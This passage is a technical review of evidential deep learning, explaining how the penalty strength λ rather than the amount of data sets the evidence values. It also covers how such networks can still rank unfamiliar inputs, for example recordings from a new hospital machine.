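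Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, distinguish two ways to calculate the loss when a network predicts a range of possible label distributions. The first averages the distributions and calculates the loss of that average, as binary cross-entropy does in the retina system. For the evenly split threshold, this loss is the same whether the evidence is 2 on each side or 20. The second calculates the loss for each possible distribution and averages the losses, as DIDO does. For the same threshold, this loss is 0.78 with evidence of 2 on each side and 0.71 with 20, and it approaches 0.69 as the evidence grows. Without a penalty, training would therefore favour complete certainty about the label distribution, whether there were ten labels or ten thousand.

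With a penalty, its strength λ decides the result. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that for a wide class of evidential losses, including the one in DIDO, the best output is

evidence for a class = true probability of the class ÷ λ

For an even split, λ = 0.25 gives evidence of 2 and 2, and λ = 0.025 gives 20 and 20. Changing λ can therefore produce both the output that seemed to represent little knowledge and the one that seemed to represent much knowledge from the same data. The formula does not include the number of training examples. When Shen, Ryu and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasing amounts of data, accuracy rose but the estimated model uncertainty stayed almost constant.

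The value of λ also affects the estimate of data noise. The true entropy of an even split is 0.69, but the average entropy under the Beta distribution is 0.62 with λ = 0.25 and 0.68 with λ = 0.025.

In Bengs and colleagues' simulation of a fair coin, model uncertainty fell with more data, as it should, but this result may not carry over to evidential networks. With λ = 1, the entropy of the fitted second-order distribution fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. The results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ, as one would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset. In evidential networks every training example carries its own penalty, so more data do not weaken it. Shen, Ryu and colleagues found an error in Bengs and colleagues' proofs, which treat the entropy of an infinitely narrow distribution as zero when it is minus infinity, but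 their own analysis supports the same criticism.

The main practical argument for evidential networks is that many uses need only a ranking. Jürgens and colleagues note that an input with less evidence than another may be more likely to be unfamiliar, even if neither total has a meaning on its own. Shen, Ryu and colleagues accept this use and compare evidential networks to detectors trained to give familiar inputs a high score. In their tests on small photographs, detection improved as λ fell, so the networks trained to assign the most evidence were the best detectors. A hospital could use such a ranking to flag recordings from a new machine, but it could not treat a total of 40 as equivalent to 40 similar recordings.

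*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) finds that evidential networks fail to learn from some training examples, which lowers their accuracy on harder tasks. It adds a term to the loss to correct this, but better accuracy alone would not make the evidence values meaningful.

Repeated gradings could supply some of the missing information, since two independent labels per image can separate ambiguity from ignorance, which a single label cannot do. Shen, Ryu and colleagues instead get it by training several networks, each on a different random subset of the data, and then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Each prediction is a label distribution, so the evidential network now has examples of what it is supposed to predict. Its estimated model uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting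 unfamiliar images and finding errors, especially on photographs in 100 classes. A hospital that used this method would need several training runs but still only one pass per recording.
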